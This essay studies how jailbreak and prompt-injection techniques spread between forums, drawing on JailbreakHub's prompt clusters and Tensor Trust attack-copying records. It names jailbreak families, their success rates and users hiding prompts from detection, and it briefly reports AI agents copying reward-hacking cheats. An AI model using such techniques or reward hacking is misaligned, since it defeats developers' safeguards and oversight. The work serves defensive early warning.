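Goel and colleagues measured structural virality in about a billion cascades on Twitter. Popular items spread in almost every conceivable way, but structural virality was typically low, even for large cascades. Popularity depended mostly on the size of the largest single broadcast.

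Structural virality differs from dispersion. One popular video could bring a jailbreak technique to viewers in six communities at once, with a *v* of less than 2, while a long chain of private messages might never leave a single community. Still, the finding suggests a weakness in any warning based on dispersion, because a technique's earlier spread may give little sign that somebody with a huge audience is about to mention it and make it widespread.

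Shape is also hard to measure because it depends on who copied from whom. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) reconstructed cascades under different assumptions about this and got significantly different distributions of structural virality. The problem would be worse for jailbreaks, because forums don't record who copied a prompt from whom. Dispersion is easier to measure because you only need to know where the posts are.

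Larger cascades are usually also deeper and broader, whatever they are about, which makes it harder to compare how different kinds of content spread. Earlier research had found that false news on Twitter spreads farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. Juul and Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compared true and false stories with cascades of equal size. False stories were still more likely to grow large, but at the same size their cascades had much the same shape as those of true stories. Videos, images, news and petitions still differed when their cascades were matched by size, so size doesn't explain all the differences between cascades.

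Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why shape can be uninformative. Consider a simple epidemic in which anyone can infect anyone else and susceptible people never run out. Each event is either an infection, with probability R0/(1 + R0), or a recovery. Any outbreak that ends with four cases involves exactly three infections, after the initial case, and four recoveries. Every possible shape therefore contains the same factor,

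$$\left(\frac{R_0}{1+R_0}\right)^3 \left(\frac{1}{1+R_0}\right)^4$$

and the shapes differ only in who happens to infect whom and in what order, which doesn't depend on R0. A higher R0 makes large outbreaks more common, but among outbreaks of four it makes no shape more likely than another.

According to Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander therefore concluded that flagging long chains or restraining accounts with many followers would slow true and false news equally, and that it would be better to make people less likely to pass on false stories. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be to make the technique stop working.

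### What this means for dispersion

Dispersion has the same problem with size. This probably doesn't explain the blog-meme result, since successful memes seem to have started more slowly than unsuccessful ones. The hashtag study avoided the problem by using the first 50 tweets of every hashtag, but it didn't match them on speed.

Dispersion can still be informative when outbreaks are the same size, because Juul's argument assumes a population without communities and covers only outbreaks that have ended. In a real community, an infection soon runs short of new people. Two outbreaks that are still growing may both have 50 cases but different numbers of recoveries, so their patterns can reveal something about how infectious they are.

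There is also some positive evidence. Community features improved the hashtag predictor, and Li and colleagues' best retweet predictor used them alongside speed. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) found that some differences in how people retweet true and false rumours remained after controlling for cascade size. This shows that matching on size needn't remove every difference, although the finding isn't about communities.

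Speed may also matter less for jailbreaks than for photos. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) studied 98 of Facebook's largest cascades, from photos that people reshared with one tap to the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people made a video and then nominated others to do the same. Cascades that demanded more effort spread more slowly, and their predictability depended on what people had to do. Carrying a prompt from a Discord server to Reddit takes longer than a tap, because someone has to copy it, perhaps adapt it, and write a new post. A technique could therefore seem slow to spread for several days while people test and rewrite it.

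Jailbreaks and photos may also spread quickly for different reasons. Facebook can show a popular photo to more people anywhere on the site, so early success easily leads to more. Reddit can do the same for a jailbreak within Reddit, but no common feed connects Reddit with private Discord servers. Somebody has to repost the technique from one to the other, and a moderator who looked only at how fast people post on each site would miss this.

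### Reddit memes from 30 minutes to seven hours

A larger version of the Reddit meme study, with 46,578 posts from 25 forums, shows how the best evidence can change within hours. Dogan and colleagues made forecasts at eight times, from 30 minutes to seven hours after posting. They scored the forecasts by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a forecaster lowers the threshold for a warning and catches more of the viral posts. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and a random one would score about 0.05, the share of posts that went viral.

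The score was 0.43 after 30 minutes, 0.65 after two hours and 0.80 after seven hours. By then the average viral post was close to its fastest growth, which left little time to act.

After two hours, timing alone scored 0.54, network features scored 0.35, and the meme's content scored about 0.13. The network features included the poster's reputation score, the size of the forum and whether the post had moved from Reddit's "New" list to its "Hot" list. Despite their name, none of them counted the communities a meme had reached, so the result provides little evidence about dispersion.

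In the model with all the information, weight shifted from network features to timing as votes accumulated. Network features carried about 60% of the weight after 30 minutes and timing about 18%. They were roughly equal after three hours, and by seven hours timing carried 58% and network features 28%. This shift makes sense because speed is hard to judge from a handful of votes. If dispersion is useful for jailbreaks, it may also be most useful before there are enough posts to measure speed well.

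The definition of "viral" probably made both kinds of feature better predictors. It combined votes, comments and crossposts, divided by the forum's subscriber count, with a smaller contribution from measures of speed such as a post's fastest growth. An early burst of votes could therefore be both a predictor and part of the outcome. Posts in small forums could also qualify with far fewer votes, which may be partly why forum size was a good predictor.

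Dogan and colleagues counted crossposts, which are posts shared from one Reddit forum to another. A record of where those crossposts went would let researchers compare memes that had reached one forum with memes that had reached several. But people may also save a meme and upload it again, so the researchers would have to match copies of the same image, as Cheng and colleagues did.

### Holding size, speed and age constant

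A fair test of dispersion would compare jailbreak techniques that are alike in size, speed and age but have reached different numbers of communities. For example, two techniques might each have 50 posts ten days after they first appear, including 15 from the last two days, but one has spread within a single community and the other across six. The researcher would count only the posts made after day ten, and repeat the comparison for many such pairs.

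Each of the three conditions rules out a different mistake. If the techniques differ in size, the one in six communities may simply have more posts. If they differ in age, an old technique that has nearly finished spreading may be compared with one that has barely begun. The recent rate also has to match, because two techniques with 50 posts after ten days have the same average speed even if one got 45 of its posts on the first day and the other got 45 on the last.

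Comparing only techniques that spread equally fast could hide part of dispersion's effect, because reaching more communities may itself make a technique spread faster. This would matter when deciding whether to cut links between communities to slow a technique down. But matching on speed is right for early warning, because moderators can already see how fast posts are appearing and need to know whether the number of communities improves the prediction.

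The follow-up also has to be long enough to catch late revivals. Cheng and colleagues stopped counting after 28 days, as did Shulman and colleagues on most sites. A jailbreak technique might go unused for longer than that and return when somebody adapts it to a new model, and a 28-day study would record it as a failure.

Exact matching requires a lot of data. Shulman and colleagues had to drop Twitter from their matched comparison even though they started with 64,000 links. Records of only 100 jailbreak techniques might yield just a few usable pairs. A more practical approach would be to build one predictor from size, speed and age and another that also uses dispersion, then test which gives better warnings about techniques that appeared after both were built.

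## JailbreakHub: how 1,405 jailbreak prompts moved between forums in 2023

JailbreakHub, the collection that Shen and colleagues built for *Do Anything Now*, is the fullest public record of jailbreaks moving between sites. It covers December 2022 to December 2023 and draws on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-collection websites and two existing datasets. In this collection, 803 accounts shared at least one jailbreak. Most of the prompts have a date as well as a source, so researchers can see where a jailbreak appeared first and how long it took to appear elsewhere.

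The collection covers a single early year and was not designed to test forecasts. On FlowGPT, where users had to name the model each prompt was for, about 93% of jailbreaks targeted the two models behind ChatGPT at the time.

### Clusters of prompts, not people

Shen and colleagues report 131 "jailbreak communities", which would be better called prompt clusters because they are groups of similar texts, not people. To form them, the researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Turning "moderator" into "moderation" takes two changes. On the usual scale, similarity is 1 minus the number of changes divided by the length of the longer text, which gives 0.8 for these two words.

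The researchers linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which produced about 4,500 links among the roughly 986,000 possible pairs (0.457%). They then used the Louvain method to divide the prompts into clusters with high modularity, and the result scored 0.851. Three other methods produced between 127 and 140 clusters, so the choice of method probably made little difference.

The use of edit distance matters more, because a prompt cluster only roughly corresponds to a technique. If someone more than doubles a prompt's length by adding text, its similarity to the original falls below 0.5 on the usual scale, even if every original word is still there. Four of the 11 largest clusters also have "DAN", the name of the best-known early jailbreak, among their most distinctive keywords. A person sorting prompts by hand might have put all four into one family.

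### Large clusters appeared in more places

About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days from the first prompt to the last. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. This is the closest result to the hashtag finding in the published research on jailbreaks.

However, these are lifetime totals, and a moderator would have needed to know how far a cluster had spread early on. A cluster that had reached seven sources by December might have been in only one when it had its first nine prompts.

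As with the blog memes, larger clusters also had more chances to reach new places. To see how much this could matter, suppose that each prompt in a cluster lands in a source at random, and that source *i* receives a share *p_i* of all jailbreaks. The expected number of sources for a cluster of *n* prompts is then

$$E(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

where (1 − *p_i*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* prompts miss source *i*. The shares range from 29% for FlowGPT, which supplied 405 of the 1,405 jailbreaks, to zero for one of the datasets. If every account contributed one prompt, a typical small cluster would have two prompts and a typical large one 24.

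| | Sources expected by chance | Sources observed |
|---|---|---|
| Small cluster (2 prompts) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Large cluster (24 prompts) | 8.2 | 7 |

So size alone could explain the whole difference. It could also explain the difference in duration, because the first and last of 24 random dates are usually much further apart than two random dates.

### Did the large clusters simply work better?

Shen and colleagues suggest another explanation. When a jailbreak works, people have a reason to post it on more platforms and write variants of it, whereas one that doesn't catch on usually vanishes soon. A jailbreak's effectiveness would then explain why it has both many prompts and many sources.

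Their tests give this some support. They put forbidden questions to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using 55 jailbreaks from the large clusters and 129 from the rest. The average success rates were close, at 68.5% and 64.4%. The difference was bigger at the top, where about 27% of the jailbreaks from large clusters succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of the others.

But many effective jailbreaks never spread far. Of the 129 prompts from smaller clusters, 50 succeeded more than 80% of the time. A model maker who tested every new prompt and expected all the effective ones to become widespread would have raised many false alarms. Dispersion might therefore improve the forecast, although luck could also explain why some effective prompts stayed obscure.

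### The 11 largest clusters

Shen and colleagues gave each of the 11 largest clusters a label and recorded when its first and last prompts appeared in 2023.

| Prompt cluster | First prompt | Last prompt | Days | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 8 February | 15 November | 280 | 40 |
| Toxic | 11 March | 7 December | 271 | 39 |
| Basic | 8 January | 11 October | 276 | 39 |
| Start Prompt | 10 February | 20 October | 252 | 35 |
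| Exception | 16 August | 17 December | 123 | 32 |
| Narrative | 28 May | 18 December | 204 | 24 |
| Anarchy | 3 April | 9 September | 159 | 22 |
| Guidelines | 16 February | 6 September | 202 | 16 |
| Fictional | 9 March | 29 November | 265 | 16 |
| Opposite | 8 January | 20 August | 224 | 14 |
| Virtualization | 28 February | 7 May | 68 | 7 |

The "Basic" cluster best fits the idea of an early warning. Its first prompt appeared on 8 January in r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit forum for sharing prompts of all kinds. Variants began to appear in other Reddit forums or on Discord on 9 February, 32 days later. That was about 12% of the way through the cluster's 276 days, so a moderator who raised the alarm then would have been eight months ahead of the last prompt. Working out how far ahead of the peak that was would require the dated prompts.

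A moderator who checked at the end of January, though, would have seen "Basic" in only one forum. It may appear to have stayed there for a month partly because the collection covers few other places that early. Only five of the 12 forums, servers and websites have any prompts from January or earlier, and four more start in February.

"Anarchy", by contrast, began on Discord on 3 April and took 109 days to reach a website and 142 to reach Reddit. By then, 89% of the period over which it was recorded had passed. The delay seems to have been deliberate, because Discord users asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, where they might be detected.

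In the first version of the study, which Shen and colleagues released in August 2023 with data up to early May, "Anarchy" already had 18 prompts by the end of April, all of them on Discord. That is twice the number it needed to count as a large cluster, so it became large in private, without spreading to other platforms. It may have spread among the six Discord servers, which would still count as dispersion, but only someone with access to several of them could have noticed.

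Any warning based on dispersion can miss the jailbreaks that work best, because people have the most reason to hide them. *PrompTrend* offers a little evidence that jailbreaks from private channels work better. In its tests, attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. A technique may stay in one place because it is unappealing or because its users are keeping it to themselves.

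"Exception" and "Narrative" are more direct evidence against the idea. Both appeared only on FlowGPT, yet they attracted 32 and 24 accounts, at least as many as the average large cluster. A rule that flagged only jailbreaks found in several sources would never have flagged either.

One possible reply is that the 254 FlowGPT accounts that shared jailbreaks may have formed several communities, so the two clusters could have been well dispersed within the site. The other is that "Exception" and "Narrative" may be a different kind of prompt. Their keywords suggest role-play, and people who want a particular sort of story may have no reason to share their prompts on a general jailbreak forum.

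The study's two versions also allow a crude comparison. In the spring, three of the eight largest clusters ("Toxic", "Opposite" and "Anarchy") were mainly on Discord, while the other five were spread more widely across platforms. By the end of the year, the three Discord clusters had involved an average of 25 accounts each, compared with 27 for the other five. "Toxic" did as well as "Basic" and was still gaining new prompts in December.

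That is hardly any difference, but it isn't strong evidence against dispersion, because all eight clusters were already large in the spring and the final totals include the accounts that had joined by then. A fair test would have to start when the clusters were small.

### Who carried the prompts?

At most 34 of the 803 accounts in the collection, or about 4%, could have shared jailbreaks in more than one source. The number of accounts that shared jailbreaks in each source adds up to 838, which is 35 more than the number of different accounts. One Discord account is known to have posted in three servers, which explains two of the 35 extra counts. The remaining 33 could come from at most 33 other accounts.

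That account was the most prolific, refining and sharing 36 jailbreaks between February and October 2023. It also discussed strategy and quickly adapted its prompts to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. It was one of 28 accounts that worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. Most accounts, 632 of the 803, shared a jailbreak only once.

A moderator who watched only the 28 accounts would probably miss some of the movement between sources. If small clusters reached one new source each and large ones six, prompts moved between sources very roughly 190 times. A few dozen busy accounts could have accounted for many of these, but others probably came from people who read a prompt in one place and posted it in another. A record of posts would show those people only in the source where they posted.

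Some accounts that look separate must also belong to the same person. *All the Pieces Matter!*, a 2026 study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, suggests how many accounts might be active in several communities when people keep the same name. It covers 50,761 accounts in nine communities on that one site. About 28% of those accounts contributed to more than one community, seven times the upper limit for JailbreakHub. Fraud and jailbreaking may attract people with different habits, but much of the gap probably arises because someone can use one name on Reddit and another on Discord.

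The Dread study also found that users cross between some communities more than others. Communities about acquiring stolen data and communities about techniques shared 3.2 times as many members as expected by chance, even after allowing for how many communities each person used. If jailbreak forums overlap in the same way, counting the sources where a prompt appears will overstate how far some prompts have spread.

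### Websites go from last to first

For most of 2023, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites later. Shen and colleagues put the average delay at 23 days. The operator of a prompt-collection website could therefore have had about three weeks' notice of a typical large cluster by watching the forums.

The delays behind that average varied widely. "Anarchy" took 109 days, so several other clusters must have reached websites in much less than 23. The average also leaves out any jailbreak that hasn't reached a website yet. It was 19.6 days in the first version of the study, which couldn't include "Anarchy" because that cluster was still only on Discord. The 23 days measure the time until a jailbreak first appears on a website, which may be well before or after its peak.

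The order changed in September 2023. Through August, Reddit and Discord together had supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreaks, but from September websites supplied at least three-quarters. Shen and colleagues think that people had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer both on a website as a kind of service, while forums became places to advertise them. By autumn, a moderator who still expected jailbreaks to reach websites last, as they had in the spring, would have been watching the wrong platforms.

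In August 2023, Shen and colleagues warned that jailbreaks were moving from public platforms to private ones, chiefly Discord. The final version of their paper, published in 2024, instead emphasises the move to public websites. Both descriptions seem to have been reasonable when they were written, which suggests that a survey of jailbreak communities may need updating every few months.

The number of available sources also changed during the year. In April 2023, all 12 forums, servers and websites were within the period for which they supplied prompts. By October only seven were, because some had gone quiet or closed. A jailbreak that reached three sources would have reached a quarter of those available in April, but nearly half in October. A measure of dispersion that didn't account for this would make the jailbreaks of late 2023 look less dispersed than they were.

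### What later studies add

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used JailbreakHub to predict spread. The closest is *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), in which Piet, Chow and colleagues wanted realistic data for training software to detect jailbreaks. They started with 2,674 prompts from the public files, more than the 1,405 that Shen and colleagues analysed, and kept about 900, because they wanted universal jailbreaks and much of the rest was role-play written for one purpose. They first discarded 1,036 such prompts, all from FlowGPT.

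This casts some doubt on whether jailbreaks moved to websites. Shen and colleagues counted a FlowGPT prompt as a jailbreak if its author had tagged it as one. If more authors put that tag on explicit stories over time, the share of jailbreaks on websites would rise even if nobody had moved there from Reddit or Discord. The same finding also weakens "Exception" and "Narrative" as counterexamples, at least for a moderator mainly worried about universal jailbreaks. The two datasets don't match exactly, though, so it isn't clear how many of the original 405 FlowGPT jailbreaks Piet and colleagues would have rejected.

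Piet and colleagues' more useful contribution may be a record of how the popularity of 76 jailbreaks changed over time. They reconstructed it from 188 Internet Archive copies of JailbreakChat, dated between February and December 2023, which showed visitors' votes on each jailbreak. They defined a jailbreak's peak as the day when its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by the most, and treated that day as when it went viral.

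For early warning, that definition puts the peak too late. The total keeps rising as long as new upvotes outnumber new downvotes, so it can be highest long after most people have lost interest. The day votes rose fastest would be a better choice. Piet and colleagues also ignored all votes from before the peak, which suited their purpose but removed the period when a moderator would want a warning. The archived copies still contain those earlier votes.

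Actual use is much harder to observe. Piet and colleagues found 54 hidden jailbreaks in a sample of nearly 20,000 ordinary chatbot requests. They examined only the requests that drew a toxic answer from a test model, so they will have missed some. Even so, jailbreaks were rare enough that following the rise and fall of any one technique would take a very large sample.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from six datasets, but they studied how complex jailbreak attempts were, not how prompts moved between sites. By most measures the attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and this changed little over time. That fits the view that people need little skill or persuasion to try a jailbreak. However, they counted a conversation as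 a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both the user's messages and the model's replies as toxic, so many of those users had probably just been rude and hadn't copied a jailbreak.

### How to test early spread with the public data

Shen and colleagues released their data, so somebody could test directly whether early dispersion predicts growth. The analysis might go as follows:

1. Remove undated prompts, repeated copies from the same source, and prompts that aren't really jailbreaks.
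2. Go through the rest in order of date and compare each prompt only with earlier ones.
3. When a cluster reaches its fifth prompt, record how many sources and accounts it has and how many days it took.
4. Count the prompts that join the cluster over the next 120 days.
5. Check whether the number of sources improves a forecast based on the number of days alone.

The second step keeps hindsight out of the clusters. Two small groups of prompts may look unrelated in March and then merge in June, when somebody writes a prompt that resembles both. Clustering the whole year's prompts at once would put both groups in one cluster from the start, with more early sources than a moderator could have linked at the time.

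Starting the count at the sixth prompt deals with the problem of lifetime totals, much as using the first 50 tweets did for hashtags. Including the number of days matters because early speed was the best predictor for Facebook photos. The researcher would also need to mark clusters that a model update cut short. For instance, the average success rate of the large clusters' jailbreaks fell from 68.5% to 10.3% in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

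Because the Reddit data end on 30 November 2023, a test with a 120-day follow-up would leave out every cluster that reached its fifth prompt after 2 August. That would exclude "Exception", one of the clearest cases against the idea. A 60-day follow-up would probably keep it, but would miss most of the growth of clusters that build up slowly.

The main obstacle is the small number of large clusters, which falls from 11 to ten without "Exception". Suppose that seven of the ten had reached at least three sources by their fifth prompt. The 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 40% to 89%. If half of the small clusters had done the same, early dispersion could still be a strong sign of growth, a weak one or no sign at all.

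Predicting the number of later prompts would be more useful than dividing clusters into large and small, because a cluster that grew from five prompts to eight would also provide some information. Using the first three prompts instead of the first five would bring in more clusters, but the measure would be cruder, since three prompts can appear in at most three sources.

The JailbreakChat votes could provide a second test. A researcher could match the 76 jailbreaks to the same or similar prompts elsewhere, count how many sources each had reached by a given date, and check whether its votes then rose. Votes are in one respect a better measure of popularity than posts, because one enthusiast who posts a jailbreak everywhere can inflate both its early spread and its later post count, but would find it harder to produce hundreds of votes.

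Any result would need checking on newer jailbreaks. Anyone designing the analysis now can find out that "Basic" spread widely and that "Anarchy" stayed on Discord for months, and could adjust the rules, even unintentionally, until they classified both correctly. Shen and colleagues planned to update the collection twice a year. If the researcher fixed the rules before looking at clusters that began after 2023, those clusters would make a fairer test.

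## Tensor Trust: which attacks players copied from one another

JailbreakHub shows where people posted a jailbreak, but not who read it, whether it worked for them or whether they later used it. The online game Tensor Trust recorded which attacks reached each player, how each attack ended and what the player did next. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used these records to find out which attacks players copied from one another.

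### The game and its attack history

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game designed to study prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to set aside an application developer's instructions, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own safety training. The two overlap, and Toyer and colleagues adapted some of the game's attacks to get commercial chatbots to answer requests they normally refused. Of the three promising attacks they tried on three chatbots, one worked reliably and the other two did no better than irrelevant text.

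In the game, a language model controls access to each player's virtual bank account. The player writes instructions telling the model to reply "access granted" only to someone who enters a secret code. Other players try to break in by submitting text, without seeing the instructions or the code. An attack succeeds only if the model's whole reply is "access granted", ignoring capitals and surrounding punctuation. If it succeeds, the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the defender's balance. If it fails, the defender earns a small reward.

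Each player also has an attack history, which shows the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply, whether the attack succeeded and how much money changed hands. Toyer and colleagues included it so that players could repair their defences, and expected them to reuse the attacks that had beaten them. The game's public feed lists only account names and amounts, so players can read other people's attacks within the game only in their own history.

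### Attacks that arrived and attacks that didn't

Chen and colleagues analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of these succeeded. The other records were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

Active players both receive and send more attacks, and they might have found the same text elsewhere, so counting how often players used attacks they had received would be misleading. For each received attack, the researchers therefore chose up to five comparison texts that other players had sent in the previous 24 hours to other accounts with the same language model and similar balances. The player had never used these texts and did not receive them in the following 14 days. Because the texts are compared for the same player at the same time, the player's skill and activity can't explain a difference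 in how often the player used them.

| What happened to the text | How often the player used it against others within a week |
|---|---|
| It beat the player's defence | 10.0% |
| It made the model reveal the secret code | 7.4% |
| It was a near-miss | 1.0% |
| It failed | 0.72% |
| It circulated but never reached the player | 0.03% |

Copying was also fast. Of all the reuse of successful attacks within two weeks, 81% came in the first day.

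In a near-miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other words, so the game scored it as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the study's questions judged that 98% of a sample of these replies granted access at least partly. Players still reused near-misses about as rarely as plain failures. They often had a better text to copy, because after 58% of near-misses the same attacker broke in within an hour, almost always with a different text. In those cases, players reused the successful text 18% of the time and the near-miss 1.4% of the time.

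Chen and colleagues compared cases in which the same text had succeeded against one player and failed against another, because successful texts might be better written and so more attractive to copy whatever the result. After controlling for the defence and the sender, success still raised the probability of reuse by 7.3 percentage points.

Seeing an attack fail, by contrast, seems to have had little effect. Players reused attacks they had seen fail more often than texts they had never received, but this gap disappeared, and even reversed, once the researchers controlled for the specific text and how many people were using it.

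### Copying what works

This pattern fits payoff-biased copying, in which people copy what they have seen work rather than what is common. Payoff-biased copying can be either a simple or a complex contagion, because those two differ in how many exposures a person needs, while payoff bias depends on what the person learns from an exposure.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2024), in *Social learning with complex contagion*, combine the two in one model. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that a person switches to a new behaviour is

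$$P = y^{\gamma} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-sG}}$$

where *y* is the share of the person's contacts who already do it, *G* is how much better it pays than what the person does now, and *s* is how strongly people respond to payoffs. If *γ* is 1, the contagion is simple. A higher *γ* makes it complex, because people are then more likely to wait until a large share of their contacts have switched.

Suppose 10% of a person's contacts use a new technique. The first factor is 0.1 under simple contagion (*γ* = 1) and 0.01 under complex contagion (*γ* = 2). The second factor is about 0.95 if the new technique works much better than the old one (*sG* = 3) and about 0.05 if it works much worse (*sG* = −3). Under simple contagion, the person switches with a probability of about 9.5% if the technique works better and 0.5% if it works worse. Under complex contagion, the probability is only about 1% even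 if the technique works better. A technique that works can therefore spread slowly if people want to see many others use it first.

In Tensor Trust, one exposure often seems to have been enough for a player to copy an attack. The 10.0% figure is measured from the first time a player received a text from anyone, and most of the copying followed within a day, although some players may have received the text again in that time. Guilbeault and colleagues list doubts about credibility as one reason people need several exposures, but a player who has just lost money to an attack has little reason to doubt that it works.

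Chen and colleagues' statistical controls show that players were less likely to reuse a given text when more people were using it, which is another hint that they were not waiting for others to adopt it. But the analysis left out anyone who had already used the text, so those who first received it late in its spread may have been the least interested.

### When popularity stands in for success

Forum users usually have less direct proof than Tensor Trust players that a jailbreak works. As Piet and colleagues describe, JailbreakChat listed prompts by net votes, so someone who took the top prompt was copying both what was popular and what had worked for others.

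It is also hard for an observer to tell whether people are copying the leader or the majority. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) studied 19 contests in which participants could see one another's code and scores, in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. Participants mostly copied the current leader, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading one. Entries therefore became more alike over time, as they would have if participants had copied the majority.

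A moderator who sees posts about a jailbreak multiply also can't easily tell whether people are copying it because it works or because it is popular. If the jailbreak stopped working, people who copied it because it worked should soon drop it, while those who copied it because it was popular might keep sharing it for a while.

People can also learn which of these cues to trust. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, had participants choose repeatedly between two options after seeing what others had chosen. The majority's choice was usually more rewarding for some participants, and the minority's for others. When then given two new options, 92% of the first group followed the majority on their first choice, compared with 30% of the second. Members of a forum whose popular prompts usually work may likewise learn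 to copy whatever is popular.

AI agents may be less selective than the players. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, but 34% still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

### Who did the copying

In 61% of cases, players who received an attack did not attack anyone in the following week, and this share was about the same whether the attack they received had succeeded or failed. When players did attack, the success of the attack they had received affected which text they used.

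Most players who copied attacks were already attacking others. Among players who had attacked nobody in the previous week, a successful attack was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be followed by reuse than a failed one. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. Of the 3,244 players who attacked someone else, only six used a received text in their first attack.

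Texts copied from other players made up 8.9% of the attacks whose origins the researchers traced, but 23.2% of successful hijacks, in which the attack made the model grant access directly. Copied texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use. Counting attacks alone would therefore have understated how much copying contributed to successful hijacks.

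However, exact texts rarely spread through long chains of players. Chen and colleagues found 3,896 cases in which a player used a text after receiving it. In 18% of them, the sender had also received the text before using it. Each copier therefore led to about 0.18 further copiers, far below the one needed for a chain to sustain itself. The longest chain ran through seven players. An exact text probably became common mainly because the people who introduced it sent it to many accounts, or because players found it outside the game.

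This suggests watching the most active accounts closely when a new jailbreak technique starts to work. Chen and colleagues similarly propose watching for high-volume accounts that reuse recently successful attacks. But they couldn't separate skill from opportunity, since someone who sends 50 attacks a week has far more chances to reuse a text than someone who sends one.

### When the defences change

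Over nine weeks, Toyer and colleagues saw Tensor Trust players move from simply asking for access to a role-play attack labelled "sentient door", and then to attacks that used a rare token. They explain that a successful technique tended to spread until most active accounts could resist it.

Chen and colleagues grouped similar texts into families and tracked what happened after a family first broke into an account. When the owner came back within a week, 78% of these break-ins led the owner to change the defence in that time, and 45% led the owner to use an attack from the same family against somebody else. The same break-in could therefore help spread an attack while making one account safer from it.

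Changing the defence helped. In 218 cases where the same family attacked both before and after the owner changed the defence, its success rate against that account fell from 54% to 24%. Its success rate against other accounts barely changed, from 30% to 28%, so a general decline in the attacks' effectiveness is an unlikely explanation. This is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because owners chose when to change their defences and attackers chose whether to return.

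A model maker can change the defence for everyone at once, and a fix could end an attack's spread without stopping every attempt. Suppose a fix lowered an attack's success rate from 54% to 24% everywhere, while players still reused 10.0% of successful attacks and 0.72% of failed ones. Out of every 100 players who received the attack, about 2.9 would reuse it, down from 5.7. If each user had previously led to 1.5 new users, each would now lead to about 0.8, and the attack would die out.

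Whether a technique still works may matter more than where it has been seen. A jailbreak that works on current models could still spread from a single forum, while one that no longer works may stop spreading even after reaching six. But effective techniques don't always spread. Players didn't reuse 90% of the attacks that had beaten them, and many effective prompts in JailbreakHub stayed obscure. Among techniques that work equally well, early spread across communities might still help identify which will become widespread.

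A fix may also end one technique without making people less likely to try others. In the conversation logs that Creo and colleagues studied, toxic replies fell in June 2023, which they attribute to model updates, but users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Toxicity is a poor measure of jailbreaking, so this is only weak evidence that people kept trying.

### How easy are jailbreaks to copy?

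Creo and colleagues based their finding that jailbreak attempts are hardly more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as length, range of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length. A random message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than a random message from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time.

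Simple wording may make a jailbreak easier to write or adapt, but it matters less for copying, because a complicated prompt is just as easy to paste. Simple techniques are also easier to invent independently, so finding one in several forums is weaker evidence of copying.

### A game without communities

Tensor Trust made success unusually easy to see and rewarded it with virtual money. Forum users, by contrast, often have to rely on other people's reports, and they may want a jailbreak out of curiosity or for one particular purpose. The game's models also date from 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78% of the attacks on other players. Newer models may be harder to attack, which could make a working attack more valuable to copy or give its owner more reason to keep it secret.

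The main measure also counts only copies that are identical apart from capitals and spacing. New use of related texts from the same family was about as common after near-misses as after successes (2.2 and 2.6 percentage points higher than after failures, respectively). Payoff bias may therefore be weaker for techniques than for individual prompts. Or players may have learned the related text from the successful attack that often came soon after a near-miss.

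The records also don't show whether players opened their attack history. Some players may have learned attacks elsewhere, since the game had active users on Discord, and 13.8% of successful hijacks used a text that others had used earlier but that the attacker had no record of receiving. Shared chats probably don't explain the main result, though. If players had learned from their attackers through chats, they should also have picked up the attackers' other texts, but they used those no more often than the matched texts that never reached them.

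Most importantly for early warning, the game provides no direct evidence about how attacks spread across communities. It usually offered players a list of about ten accounts to attack, with balances similar to their own, so a text's path depended partly on which players had similar balances that day. Chen and colleagues didn't map communities or test whether texts that reached several groups early became more common later.

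Somebody could try this with the public data by grouping players by who attacked whom, then comparing texts with the same number of early users and success rate. But the groups would keep changing as players won and lost money. Jailbreak forums would provide a better test, with techniques matched on how well they work as well as on size, speed and age.

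## Sexualised AI images: the waves of January 2024 and winter 2025–26

The attacks in Tensor Trust spread among players of a single game, but misuse of AI image generators has at least twice spread from small groups of users to an audience of millions. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift reached X from 4chan and Telegram. Two years later, X users used Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Journalists, researchers and regulators have dated both waves well enough to estimate how much warning a moderator could have had.

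### Taylor Swift, January 2024

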